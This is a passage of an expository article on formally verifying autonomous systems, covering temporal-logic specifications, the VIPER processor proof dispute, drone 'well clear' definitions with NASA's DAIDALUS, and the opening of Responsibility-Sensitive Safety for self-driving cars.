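# Formal definitions of autonomy, decision-making and control for verifying AI systems

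## What verification establishes, and why it depends on definitions

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs. More recently, researchers have tried to extend it to autonomous systems, meaning vehicles, aircraft and software that choose their own actions with little human direction. A proof applies only to the requirement as written. This seldom causes trouble for a circuit that adds two numbers, because people agree on what addition is. But people disagree about what it means for an operator to be "in control" of a machine, and an operator can have control in one sense and lack it in another. The word "autonomy" also has no universally agreed meaning, as Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) concede in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*,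 a statement by a working group of the engineering body IEEE.

### Specifications, models and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. It consists of properties, which are single requirements, each either true or false of the system's behaviour. For example, "the lift never moves with its doors open" is a property, but "the lift is safe" is not one until somebody lists what "safe" covers.

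Many apparent rules fail this test. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives the example of Rule 163 of Britain's Highway Code, which tells overtaking drivers to return to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Learner drivers pick up from an instructor what counts as cutting in, but a checking program needs a distance or a formula for calculating one.

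Proofs are about mathematical objects, so to verify a physical system such as a lift, engineers first describe it and its surroundings in mathematics, leaving out what they take to be irrelevant. They then prove things about this description, which is called the model. The model often has to include both a controller and the thing it controls, because each affects the other over time. Engineers call such a pair a closed loop.

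A proof is a chain of valid inference steps from the model to the property. Unlike a test, it covers every behaviour the model allows, including those nobody thought to test. When a property is false, the attempt to prove it may instead produce a counterexample, which is a specific behaviour that breaks the property, such as a sequence of button presses after which the lift moves off with its doors open. Engineers often find a counterexample more useful than a proof, since they can replay it and see what went wrong.

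Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification says what people need. A lift that never moves satisfies the property about doors, so it would pass verification, but a specification that allows such a lift should fail validation. Certification comes after both and is an authority's formal acceptance, based on evidence, that people may use a system for a stated purpose, as when a regulator approves an aircraft, whether a person or a program flies it.

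### "Always" and "eventually"

Most requirements on a moving machine involve time, and engineers write them in temporal logic, a family of notations for statements about how things change. The two main operators are "always" and "eventually". "Always p" is true if p holds at every moment from now on. "Eventually within t seconds p" is true if p holds at some moment in the next t seconds. Papers shorten these to G (for "globally") and F (for "finally") and attach the time limits as a subscript. The version that handles continuous measurements such as speed and distance is called signal temporal logic, or STL.

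The operators combine. With an arrow for "if ... then", the requirement that a machine stop within 2 seconds of any press of its button becomes:

always (press → eventually within 2 s (speed = 0))

This formula requires less than it appears to. The machine may stop for an instant and set off again, because the formula doesn't require it to stay stopped. A machine whose button is never pressed also satisfies the formula. Changing the order of the operators, to "eventually within 2 s (always (speed = 0))", would require the machine to stop within 2 seconds of being switched on and never move again.

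Translating English requirements into logic can introduce errors. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on automating this translation with a language model, warns that small mistakes of structure or number can change what a formula means, so a translator must get the variables, comparisons, thresholds, operators and time intervals all right. *DeepSTL* (2021) surveyed English requirements from the engineering literature and found some so ambiguous that several different formulas fit them. "The machine shall stop within 2 seconds" is arguably ambiguous in this way, since a reader cannot tell whether a momentary halt would be enough.

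### A cart with a stop button

A powered cart travels through a warehouse at 3 m/s while an operator watches it and holds a stop button. When the operator presses the button, the cart brakes steadily and stops within 1 second, after travelling another 1.5 m. The operator can see obstacles 5 m ahead of the cart and takes 1.5 seconds to notice one and press the button. Is the operator in control?

| What "in control" means | Property | True of the cart? |
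|---|---|---|
| The operator has a stop button | always (button present) | Yes |
| Every press stops the cart within 2 s | always (press → eventually within 2 s (speed = 0)) | Yes, with 1 s to spare |
| The operator can always prevent a collision | always (gap to obstacle > 0), for an operator who presses 1.5 s after an obstacle comes into view | No |

The third property fails because the cart needs 6 m to stop and the operator has only 5 m of warning. The cart covers 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 m during the operator's 1.5 seconds of reaction, and braking adds 1.5 m. In the counterexample, an obstacle comes into view at 5 m, the operator presses when the gap has shrunk to half a metre, and the cart hits the obstacle about a fifth of a second later at roughly 2.4 m/s.

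It also required translating "can prevent", a claim about what the operator is able to do, into a temporal-logic property, which describes what happens. Pressing earlier never makes things worse in this case, so it is enough to check an operator who presses at the first possible moment. If that operator hits the obstacle, no operator with the same reflexes could have avoided it.

A designer can repair the cart by giving the operator more than 6 m of view, cutting the reaction time below about 1.17 seconds, or slowing the cart to 2.5 m/s, at which speed it needs 4.8 m to stop with the same brakes. A designer who had only the first two properties would not have thought of these repairs, because the cart already satisfies both.

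The definitions also differ in how much of the world the model must include. For the second property, an engineer needs to model only the button and the brakes, and can measure both on a bench. The third also depends on the operator's eyesight and reflexes, the lighting, and an assumption that obstacles stand still. Each of these enters the model as a number or a guess that might be wrong. If the engineer had taken the reaction time from an alert volunteer who managed 1 second, the modelled cart would need 4.5 m to stop and the third property could be validly proved, but a tired operator at the end of a shift would still hit the obstacle.

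A manufacturer that proved the second property could truthfully advertise "formally verified operator control" under its own definition of control, but buyers would probably think it had proved the third.

### VIPER

In the late 1980s Britain's Ministry of Defence brought to market VIPER (verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability), a microprocessor whose main attraction was a proof that it conformed to its formal specification. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott developed it at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), the ministry's electronics laboratory in Malvern. They intended it for uses where a fault could kill people, such as aviation and nuclear plant control, and they kept it very simple. It had few instructions and no interrupts in the usual sense, and it halted if it detected an error. A 1988 advertisement offered both the specification and the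 proof. In *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'*, Kershaw (1989) wrote that "a complete chain of proof exists" between the gate-level designs and the specification.

The word "chain" referred to four descriptions of the same processor, each more detailed than the last. The first specified how each instruction changes the registers and memory that a programmer can see. The second, the "major-state machine", broke an instruction into phases such as fetching and calculating. The third, the "block model", showed the main components and how they connect. The fourth described the logic gates from which manufacturers make the chip. A direct proof from the first description to the last was beyond the methods of the time, so the team planned to prove that each description correctly implemented the one before it. The evidence for these links varied greatly in quality.

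| Link | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification to major-state machine | A complete machine-checked proof of over a million steps | Any treatment of arithmetic; any connection to the lower links |
| Top-level specification to block model | A partial proof of over 7 million steps | The final comparison of results |
| Block model to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case; a proof for the whole arithmetic unit |

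The first two rows are the work of Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, whom RSRE had engaged to produce proofs that a computer could check step by step. Cullyer had already proved the first link with pencil and paper in three weeks. The mechanical proof took six months and exposed mistakes in the major-state machine that invalidated his proof. In the faulty description, the processor tested for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips did not have this fault, which meant that the description used in the proof was only informally connected to the chips on sale.

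The proof Cohn completed represents the arithmetic unit by the same unexamined expression at both levels, so it would hold even if VIPER could not add correctly. Cohn writes in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that verification at that level "does not actually ensure very much". The block model does include arithmetic, but Cohn (1988), *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, describes the proof for that model as only partially completed. She stopped because she lacked resources and a worked-out theory of operations on strings of bits.

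NASA then commissioned a review from a Texas company, Computational Logic. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) examined every link in the chain. At the bottom, they found that RSRE had never proved that its test patterns covered all cases. The 32-bit arithmetic unit was too large for the method, so the team checked 4-bit slices of it and relied on ordinary engineering argument for the whole. The team also translated descriptions by hand from one computer language to another, without proving that the translations preserved the meaning.

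Two of Brock and Hunt's findings concern the specification itself, so further proofs could not have fixed them. The top-level specification left out resets and memory time-outs, so the proofs could not cover some of the safety features for which a customer might choose VIPER. It also described addition only as an operation on strings of bits, without stating that the result represents the sum of two signed numbers or when the overflow signal should appear. Even a complete chain of proof down to the gates would not have established that VIPER adds correctly in the sense a programmer cares about. Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", though they granted that the designers had simulated the chip extensively and checked it informally.

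Computational Logic was developing its own verified processor, which is a reason for some caution about its verdict. But Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft, according to the sociologist MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*, and Kershaw accepted in his foreword to the published review that the proof was incomplete. A better objection, which MacKenzie also reports, is that most of mathematics lacks fully formal proofs too, so the reviewers' standard may be too strict. This has some force against the complaints about rigour, but it doesn't apply to resets and time-outs, for which there was not even an informal proof.

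In July 1990 a *Computer Weekly* article, which Windley (1990) passed on to other researchers in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, reported that VIPER's first commercial user was threatening legal action. The user was Teknis, an Australian firm building railway-crossing controls. The ministry replied that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words". In January 1991 a different company, Charter Technologies, issued a writ for negligent misrepresentation. Charter was a small English firm that had licensed VIPER technology to sell tools for it, and it alleged that nobody had proved the design and that it had wasted its money as a result.

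No court ruled on the question. The ministry denied the claim and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May 1991, dropped the lawsuit and headed into liquidation, according to an article in *The Independent* reprinted by RISKS Digest (1991). If the case had gone ahead, judges would have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof, at least for computers.

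The ministry told Parliament that month that theoreticians were debating how far VIPER was "proved", that nobody had found an error in the design, and that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used the chip (Hansard 1991). Three years earlier, another minister had expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988). The dispute over proof only partly explains why this did not happen. MacKenzie notes that the chip was too slow and simple for many uses and that engineers preferred processors they knew, bugs included. On the available evidence, VIPER may well have been unusually sound hardware, but its sellers did not have the proof they had advertised.

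Cohn concluded from the affair that no one should call a device "verified" without saying at what level, against what specification and under what assumptions. She also pointed out that no proof can close the gap between the designers' intentions and the top-level specification, or the gap between the lowest-level description and the physical chip. More recent work comes closer to her rule. The universities of Oxford and Cambridge and the company lowRISC have produced a proof about CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor with added memory protection. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* reports that the proof shows the processor performs the same memory operations as its formal specification for any stream of instructions. Electronic Specifier's *Formal verification further enhances CHERIoT-Ibex* adds that the proof is unbounded, meaning that it holds for all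 possible executions and not just for a limited number of steps. A buyer can tell roughly what the proof covers from those two statements, and can ask about the rest.

### Whether people can read a specification

Validation checks whether a specification matches what people intended, so someone has to read the specification and judge it. Researchers in formal methods have often presented this as a strength of their approach, arguing that a formula has an exact meaning and people can therefore inspect it to see how a robot will behave. In *STL*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this. They found 25 papers published between 2012 and 2022 that claimed this sort of interpretability, but none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

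Sixty-two adults took part in the test, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. They looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red agents. Each participant saw 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each case gave a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic that blue's plans had to satisfy, shown as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. The participant then chose whether every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it but lets blue lose. Participants received instructions and practice questions with feedback beforehand, and they earned more for correct answers.

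On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is better than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers, but worse than the 50% expected from always answering "valid", because half the specifications in the pool were valid.

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they also approved more than half of the specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop once they find one winning plan, when they need to consider all plans. An inspector with that habit would approve the cart's stop button after imagining one case in which someone presses it in time.

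Unfamiliar symbols explain little of this. Participants preferred the English version, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 people who rated themselves familiar were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers had confused precise meaning with human interpretability.

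It is unclear how far this carries over to real validation. The participants were new to the game, the experts were few, and Siu and colleagues decline to predict from it how people would do with real robots. But the task was also simpler than real validation in some ways. The specifications were about a paragraph long, far shorter than those of any working system, and the researchers had already settled what blue was trying to achieve, which is often disputed in practice. Whether every plan that meets a formula wins a given game has an exact answer, and computers are good at finding such answers. It seems sensible to leave that question to computers where possible and have people judge whether winning the game, as defined, is what anybody wants, since no proof can settle that.

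To answer that, people still need to understand what a specification permits. Siu and colleagues suggest training readers more like auditors, to look for ways to break rules, and asking them to choose among several specifications instead of approving a single one. They also suggest showing example runs next to the formula, but they have not yet tested whether any of this helps. For the cart, the operator would see the second property next to a run that satisfies it, in which the press comes, the brakes work as promised, and the cart still hits the obstacle.

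## Drones and the rule to stay "well clear"

US aviation rules include a rule similar to "do not cut in". Pilots must keep watch to see and avoid other aircraft, and when another aircraft has the right of way, they may not pass "over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". The rules do not specify a distance for "well clear". Pilots decide by looking out of the window and judging where the other aircraft is going, so two careful pilots may reach different decisions.

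The remote pilot of a drone can't look out of a window to see other aircraft. Radar and radio receivers supply the positions of those aircraft as numbers, and software that warns the pilot needs limits to compare the numbers with. In 2009 a workshop sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed that drones carry equipment able to "remain well clear from and avoid collisions with other airborne traffic". Pilots had managed for decades without a definition of "well clear", but engineers could not build or test the equipment until somebody defined it.

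*Unmanned Aircraft Systems in the National Airspace System*, by Muñoz, Dutle and colleagues, describes the effort to define "well clear" numerically. In 2011 the Pentagon set up a Sense and Avoid Science and Research Panel (SARP) to recommend a definition. In 2013 RTCA, an organisation that develops aviation standards, formed Special Committee 228 (SC-228) to write equipment standards based on that definition. The formal-methods group at NASA's Langley Research Center, to which Muñoz and Dutle belonged, worked with both and did much of the mathematics.

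The protected zone around a drone had to be large enough not to alarm controllers and other pilots, but small enough not to disrupt traffic. It also had to work with TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that the US requires on aircraft with more than 30 seats. When TCAS II detects a threat, it issues a "resolution advisory", which directs the crew to keep or increase their vertical distance from the other aircraft. The resulting manoeuvres can be drastic, so a drone should stay far enough away to avoid triggering an advisory. The panel therefore used the TCAS II formula with different thresholds.

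### The formula

Two aircraft violate well clear when they are too close horizontally and vertically at the same time. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, give the full condition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

violation = horizontal violation AND vertical violation

horizontal violation = (r ≤ DMOD) OR (d ≤ HMD AND 0 ≤ τmod ≤ TAUMOD)

vertical violation = (h ≤ ZTHR) OR (0 ≤ tcoa ≤ TCOA)

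| Quantity | Meaning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| r | Horizontal distance between the aircraft now | DMOD = 4,000 ft |
| d | Horizontal distance at their closest approach, if both hold course and speed | HMD = 4,000 ft |
| τmod | "Modified tau", an estimate of the time to closest approach | TAUMOD = 35 s |
| h | Difference in altitude now | ZTHR = 450 ft |
| tcoa | Time until they reach the same altitude | TCOA = 0 s |

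Setting TCOA to zero switches off the vertical time test, because tcoa is always positive for aircraft converging in altitude and the formula sets it to −1 for all others. The vertical condition is therefore an altitude difference of 450 ft or less.

Horizontally, any distance up to 4,000 ft counts as a violation, regardless of the aircraft's courses or speeds. Beyond that, there is a violation only if their present courses will soon bring them within 4,000 ft of each other. Aircraft on parallel courses a mile apart are well clear at any speed.

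"Soon" means a modified tau of 35 seconds or less. For aircraft that are getting closer,

τmod = (r² − DMOD²) / (r × c)

where c is the closing speed, the rate at which r is shrinking. For aircraft that are not getting closer, τmod is −1 and the time test fails.

Suppose that a drone and another aircraft fly head-on at the same altitude, closing at 600 ft/s (about 355 knots). The altitude difference and the predicted miss distance are both zero, so only r and τmod matter. At 24,000 ft apart,

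τmod = (24,000² − 4,000²) / (24,000 × 600) = 38.9 s

and the aircraft are well clear. Ten seconds later they are 18,000 ft apart, τmod is 28.5 s, and they are in violation. They crossed the boundary at about 21,700 ft, some 36 seconds before they would collide.

If one aircraft were instead overtaking the other at 60 ft/s, the boundary would lie at about 5,200 ft. No single distance would suit both encounters. At 21,700 ft, the drone's pilot would get warnings about slowly approaching traffic that was still minutes away. At 5,200 ft, the pilots in the head-on encounter would have less than 9 seconds left.

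### Tests for the definition itself

The panel had several candidate definitions of "well clear". According to Dutle (2024) in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, its members first considered experiments, pilots' experience and other partly subjective evidence. The Langley group then proposed mathematical properties that any acceptable definition should have and began proving or disproving that each candidate had them, which tested the specification itself rather than a system built to meet it.

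The group used PVS (Prototype Verification System), an interactive theorem prover. A person writes definitions and claims in its notation and directs the proof, and the program checks every step. *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems* (Muñoz, 2015) lists three properties: symmetry, local convexity and inclusion.

Symmetry means that both aircraft in a pair get the same answer. A definition based on an ellipse stretched along each aircraft's own direction of flight would not be symmetric. An aeroplane could be inside a drone's ellipse while the drone was outside the aeroplane's. The drone's software would then report a violation and the aeroplane's would not, though each operator could show that their own equipment was working correctly.

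Modified tau is symmetric. Exchanging the two aircraft reverses the sign of both their relative position and their relative velocity. The formula uses only the lengths of these vectors, which stay the same, and their dot product, in which the two minus signs cancel.

Local convexity means that if neither aircraft changes course or speed, there is at most one continuous period of violation. Early versions of TCAS used plain tau, the distance divided by the closing speed, and a definition built on plain tau can lack this property. *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS*, by Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, gives an example with thresholds of 1 nautical mile and 30 seconds, in which a drone flying at 150 knots crosses the path of an aircraft at 350 knots. The two are in violation at 91 seconds, well clear at 98 and in violation again at 105.

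The gap appears because the closing speed falls towards zero as two aircraft pass each other, and dividing by it gives an ever larger "time to closest approach" when closest approach is only seconds away. A remote pilot would see the alert clear and might turn back on course just before closest approach. Subtracting DMOD² in modified tau prevents this. For aircraft that will pass within 4,000 ft of each other, τmod falls steadily to zero as they reach that distance, and from there the distance test applies.

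Prediction also depends on local convexity. The Langley detection algorithm takes the aircraft's current positions and velocities and returns one start time and one end time. The group proved in PVS that, if both aircraft keep flying straight, they will be in violation at a given moment if and only if it falls between those two times. If a violation could stop and then resume, no such algorithm could exist, because any single interval would either include some safe moments or leave out some unsafe ones.

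Inclusion means that the well-clear zone contains the whole zone in which TCAS II issues advisories. Without it, an airliner's crew could receive an urgent instruction to climb away from a drone whose display showed that it was well clear. The rule is meant to prevent such emergency manoeuvres, but the drone's pilot would have caused one while obeying it.

The Langley group proved that the well-clear zone contains the TCAS zone for suitable thresholds, but the thresholds the panel chose are not always suitable. TCAS II uses larger thresholds at higher altitudes, and above 10,000 ft some of them exceed the well-clear values. Its vertical thresholds exceed the well-clear values at every altitude. Muñoz and colleagues reply that SC-228's standard mainly concerns airspace below 10,000 ft, and that the alerting software can use an enlarged well-clear zone, which they proved contains the TCAS zone.

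In flight tests, TCAS II still sometimes issued an advisory before the drone had violated even the enlarged zone. The theorem was correct, but it assumes that both systems use the same positions and velocities. The drone's software took these from satellite navigation, while TCAS II estimates movement by tracking transponder signals. When its estimate is poor, TCAS II may skip the miss-distance test (d ≤ HMD) and then treat an aircraft that will pass at a safe distance like one on a collision course.

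The panel nevertheless accepted the three properties as necessary for any definition of well clear. According to Muñoz, the properties helped the panel discard two of the three definitions proposed at the time. This is fairly good evidence that checking for the properties was worthwhile, since experts had proposed the definitions that failed.

### Alerts that stop too early

Software has to warn a pilot before a violation happens. It issues alerts at several levels of urgency, some of which use enlarged thresholds. These alerts behaved in unexpected ways. Muñoz and Narkawicz (2016) traced the behaviour by formal analysis in *Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft* and recommended a correction, which the standards body adopted.

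The correction was probably to keep HMD equal to DMOD whenever anyone enlarges the zone. A prototype alert table from NASA kept DMOD at 0.75 nautical miles for every alert level but raised HMD to 1 or 1.5 nautical miles for the less urgent ones. The standard, as published in 2017, sets both to 0.66 nautical miles (about 4,000 ft) at every level. The Langley group's account of the theorems also states the condition HMD = DMOD.

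If HMD is larger than DMOD, two aircraft can leave the zone while they are still getting closer. Suppose an engineer raises HMD to 6,000 ft as a precaution but leaves DMOD at 4,000 ft. Two aircraft at the same altitude, with a relative speed of 300 ft/s, are going to pass 5,000 ft apart. They enter the enlarged zone about 32 seconds before their closest approach and leave it about 3 seconds before. Their distance never falls to 4,000 ft, so the distance test is never met, and modified tau rises sharply as the closing speed approaches zero, just as plain tau does.

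Local convexity does not catch this fault, because there is still only one period of violation. Dutle lists another property, "convergence", that does catch it by requiring any period of violation to include the moment of closest approach. So an apparently harmless safety margin showed that the original three tests were incomplete.

### From the proofs to working software

The Langley group built the definition into DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems), a free software library. It predicts violations, issues alerts and shows the remote pilot the "bands" of headings, speeds and climb rates that would lead to a violation. If a violation has begun or is unavoidable, it shows which manoeuvres would end it soonest. The pilot chooses what to do.

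The PVS proofs cover this guidance as well as the definition. One theorem is that the algorithm marks a heading as a conflict exactly when turning to it would cause a violation within the lookahead period. But the proofs apply to mathematical versions of the algorithms, which use exact real numbers. The Java and C++ programs that people run use rounded numbers, and the group considered a full proof of those programs too difficult.

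Instead, they ran the programs and the mathematical versions on 95 encounters that the US Air Force, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA had designed to be hard, each with about 180 time steps. They compared two sets of bands by sampling 400 points in each band, and recorded a disagreement if more than 1% of the points differed. Muñoz and colleagues report disagreement in less than 0.1% of the steps. This link is a test, like the simulations at the bottom of VIPER's chain, but the Langley group calls it one and states its tolerances.

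SC-228 included DAIDALUS in its standard, DO-365, as the reference implementation against which others can compare their own. It is in Appendix G, according to NASA's *Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)*. The FAA issued matching technical orders in October 2017. Dutle reports that by 2024 DAIDALUS was also part of equipment in use, including the US Navy's Guardian system.

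All the theorems about prediction assume that positions and velocities are accurate and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. In the model, the drone may turn or accelerate, but only at a constant rate, after which it too flies straight. If the other aircraft turns, the old prediction no longer holds and the software must make a new one from the next set of data. *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes a later version that adds an allowance for sensor error.

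### Too many alerts near airports

The 2017 standard excludes operations around airports, where aircraft routinely fly closer together. Rorie, Monk and colleagues studied these operations in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, in which 18 pilots flew simulated drones on approaches to an airport. All had flown crewed aircraft and half had experience with drones. Four of every six approaches included a scripted conflict.

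Ordinary traffic flying parallel to the runway was half a nautical mile from it, inside the 0.66-mile threshold. Alerts were triggered by 536 aircraft, 60% of which were not part of a scripted conflict. Only about one in ten of the unscripted aircraft that triggered one of the two most urgent alerts went on to violate well clear.

With so many alerts, pilots responded more slowly. Those with the full display took 28 seconds on average to act on a "corrective" alert, compared with 18 seconds in earlier trials away from airports. For the more urgent "warning" they took 18 seconds, compared with 10. Of the aircraft that triggered either alert, 37% ended up in violation, compared with about 3% in the earlier trials. The 37% figure is not an estimate of how often violations would happen at a real airport, because the researchers had arranged many of the conflicts, and in a third of the violations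 the first alert came less than 15 seconds ahead. But they attributed 63% of the violations to the pilots, most often because the pilots had hesitated.

Rorie and colleagues had also tried removing some of the alerts and guidance from the display, but this made no significant difference to performance. The problem was the definition, which set a protected zone too large to distinguish a threat from an aircraft flying safely past. Controllers in the simulated tower seemed to agree. They were mostly satisfied with the drones' behaviour, and typically judged separation inadequate only when an intruder had penetrated more than half of the protected zone. The formula had replaced human judgement of "well clear", but near airports it did not match that judgement. Rorie and colleagues concluded that airports needed their own definition.

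### Aircraft without transponders

SC-228 also reconsidered encounters with "non-cooperative" aircraft, which carry no transponder. TCAS II cannot detect these aircraft, so the definition of "well clear" for these encounters need not contain the TCAS zone. A smaller zone would also help small drones, many of which cannot carry the powerful radar that the 2017 standard requires. Earlier work had produced four candidate definitions, all with the same 450 ft vertical threshold.

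| Candidate | DMOD and HMD | Modified tau | Chance that a violation becomes a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWC1 | 2,000 ft | 15 s | 5% |
| DWC2 | 2,200 ft | 0 s | 5% |
| DWC3 | 1,500 ft | 15 s | 6.9% |
| DWC4 | 2,500 ft | 25 s | 3.7% |

The percentages come from NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) and apply when nobody takes avoiding action. A near-collision means that two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

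In *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, Chen, Gill and colleagues simulated a million encounters for small, slow drones and another million for a group that included larger and faster ones. DAIDALUS supplied the guidance, and a simulated pilot followed it after realistic delays, such as 11 seconds to consult air traffic control about a corrective alert. When small drones had perfect sensors, near-collisions were about equally rare under all four candidate definitions and the much larger 2017 definition.

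When drones could detect aircraft only within 2 nautical miles, near-collisions became much more common under DWC4 and the 2017 definition, because an intruder was sometimes already inside the zone when the drone first detected it. DWC2 needed the shortest detection range because it has no time term. SC-228 chose DWC2 based on these results and those in *Detect-and-Avoid Alerting Performance for High-Speed UAS and Non-Cooperative Aircraft*, by Cone, Wu and Lee. The DWC2 zone is a cylinder with a radius of 2,200 ft that extends 450 ft above and below the drone.

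Under this definition, the two aircraft in the head-on example are well clear at 18,000 ft and remain so until less than 4 seconds before they would collide. The pilot gets more warning than that, because alerts come before a predicted violation. If the software gives its most urgent warning 25 seconds before the violation, as in the 2017 standard, the pilot hears it when the aircraft are about 17,200 ft apart. But the time to react now comes entirely from the alerts, so a proof that a drone always stays well clear of such aircraft guarantees much less than it would under the 2017 definition.

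The simulations also show roughly how much the assumptions behind the proofs matter. Most of the remaining danger came from encounters in which one aircraft made a planned manoeuvre within 30 seconds of closest approach. Chen and colleagues conclude that no choice of well-clear definition can remove this risk. The sensors' field of view also had a large effect. The radar specified for larger drones does not cover the area behind them. With that limit, the near-collision risk ratio, which compares the risk with and without the system, was about five times that for small drones with all-round detection. Better sensors or earlier knowledge of other aircraft's intentions would probably improve safety more than changing the well-clear threshold by a few hundred feet.

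### Small drones in 2026

For small drones, the standard ASTM F3442/F3442M-23 sets the loss of well clear at 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically, according to *Detect and Avoid*, the documentation of the open-source autopilot PX4. One of PX4's modes offers these values as defaults. A small drone that passes 300 ft below an aeroplane is well clear by this standard but would violate the 450 ft threshold.

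The FAA has sponsored a project called ASSURE A68 to find out whether such distances are still appropriate. In Unmanned Airspace's *Unifly completes FAA ASSURE A68 detect-and-avoid research work*, Unifly, which supplied traffic-management services for the project, reported that the existing thresholds were workable where surveillance and communications were good enough. The project also explored smaller horizontal distances under specific conditions. The article is Unifly's press release about its own services and contains no figures.

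The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight, where nobody on the ground can watch for other aircraft by eye. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) covers safety fears about the proposal. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline that month.

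## Safe distance and blame for self-driving cars

Cars have to pass within a few metres of each other, whereas aircraft can keep thousands of feet apart. When a car is surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy motorway, nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) concludes from this that no car can be absolutely safe, and that forbidding cars to get into such positions would mean "staying in the parking lot".

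All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They wanted a proof because they thought road testing would take too long. Showing statistically that a car is a thousand times less likely than a human driver to have a fatal accident would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They set out to prove that a car will never cause a crash, because nobody can prove that it will never be involved in one.

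Assigning blame for a crash requires a definition of "cause". Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) bases its definition on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: a driver should not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way, and should be careful where visibility is limited and avoid a crash if possible without causing another.

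### The safe-distance formula

For the first rule, RSS defines a minimum gap between a car and the one in front. In the worst case it considers, the front car brakes hard without warning while the rear car is speeding up. After a short response time the rear car brakes too, and the gap is safe if the cars still do not collide. With simplified symbols, the minimum is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f), or zero if this is negative

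| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 30 m/s each (108 km/h) |
| ρ | Rear car's response time | 1 s |
| a | Rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_r | Minimum braking the rear car commits to afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| b_f | Maximum braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the rear car covers 30 + 1 = 31 m during the response time and reaches 32 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after another 32² / (2 × 4) = 128 m. The front car stops in 30² / (2 × 8) = 56 m. The rear car therefore travels about 103 m further than the front car and needs a gap at least that long.

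Comparing the stopping points is enough only if the cars cannot collide earlier. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains why they cannot. The front car brakes harder than the rear car, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

This reasoning fails if the rear car brakes harder than the front car. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² without delay, while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The rear car needs 56 m to stop and the front car needs 100 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But a rear car 1 m behind would hit the front car in about a tenth of a second.

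If the rear car in the original example commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls from 103 m to about 60 m. The same theorem now classifies a gap of 80 m as safe instead of dangerous. The difference might matter to a passenger, because the UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, according to a standards overview by IEEE (2022). A car following at 60 m may therefore need an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a crash, whereas gentler braking is enough at 103 m.

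### From a distance to a theorem

Hasuo describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The condition depends only on current quantities, such as positions and speeds, so a computer can check it at any moment. The response is a way of driving that avoids a collision if it begins while the condition holds. For a car following another, the condition is that the gap exceeds d, and the response is to start braking at b_r or harder within ρ seconds.

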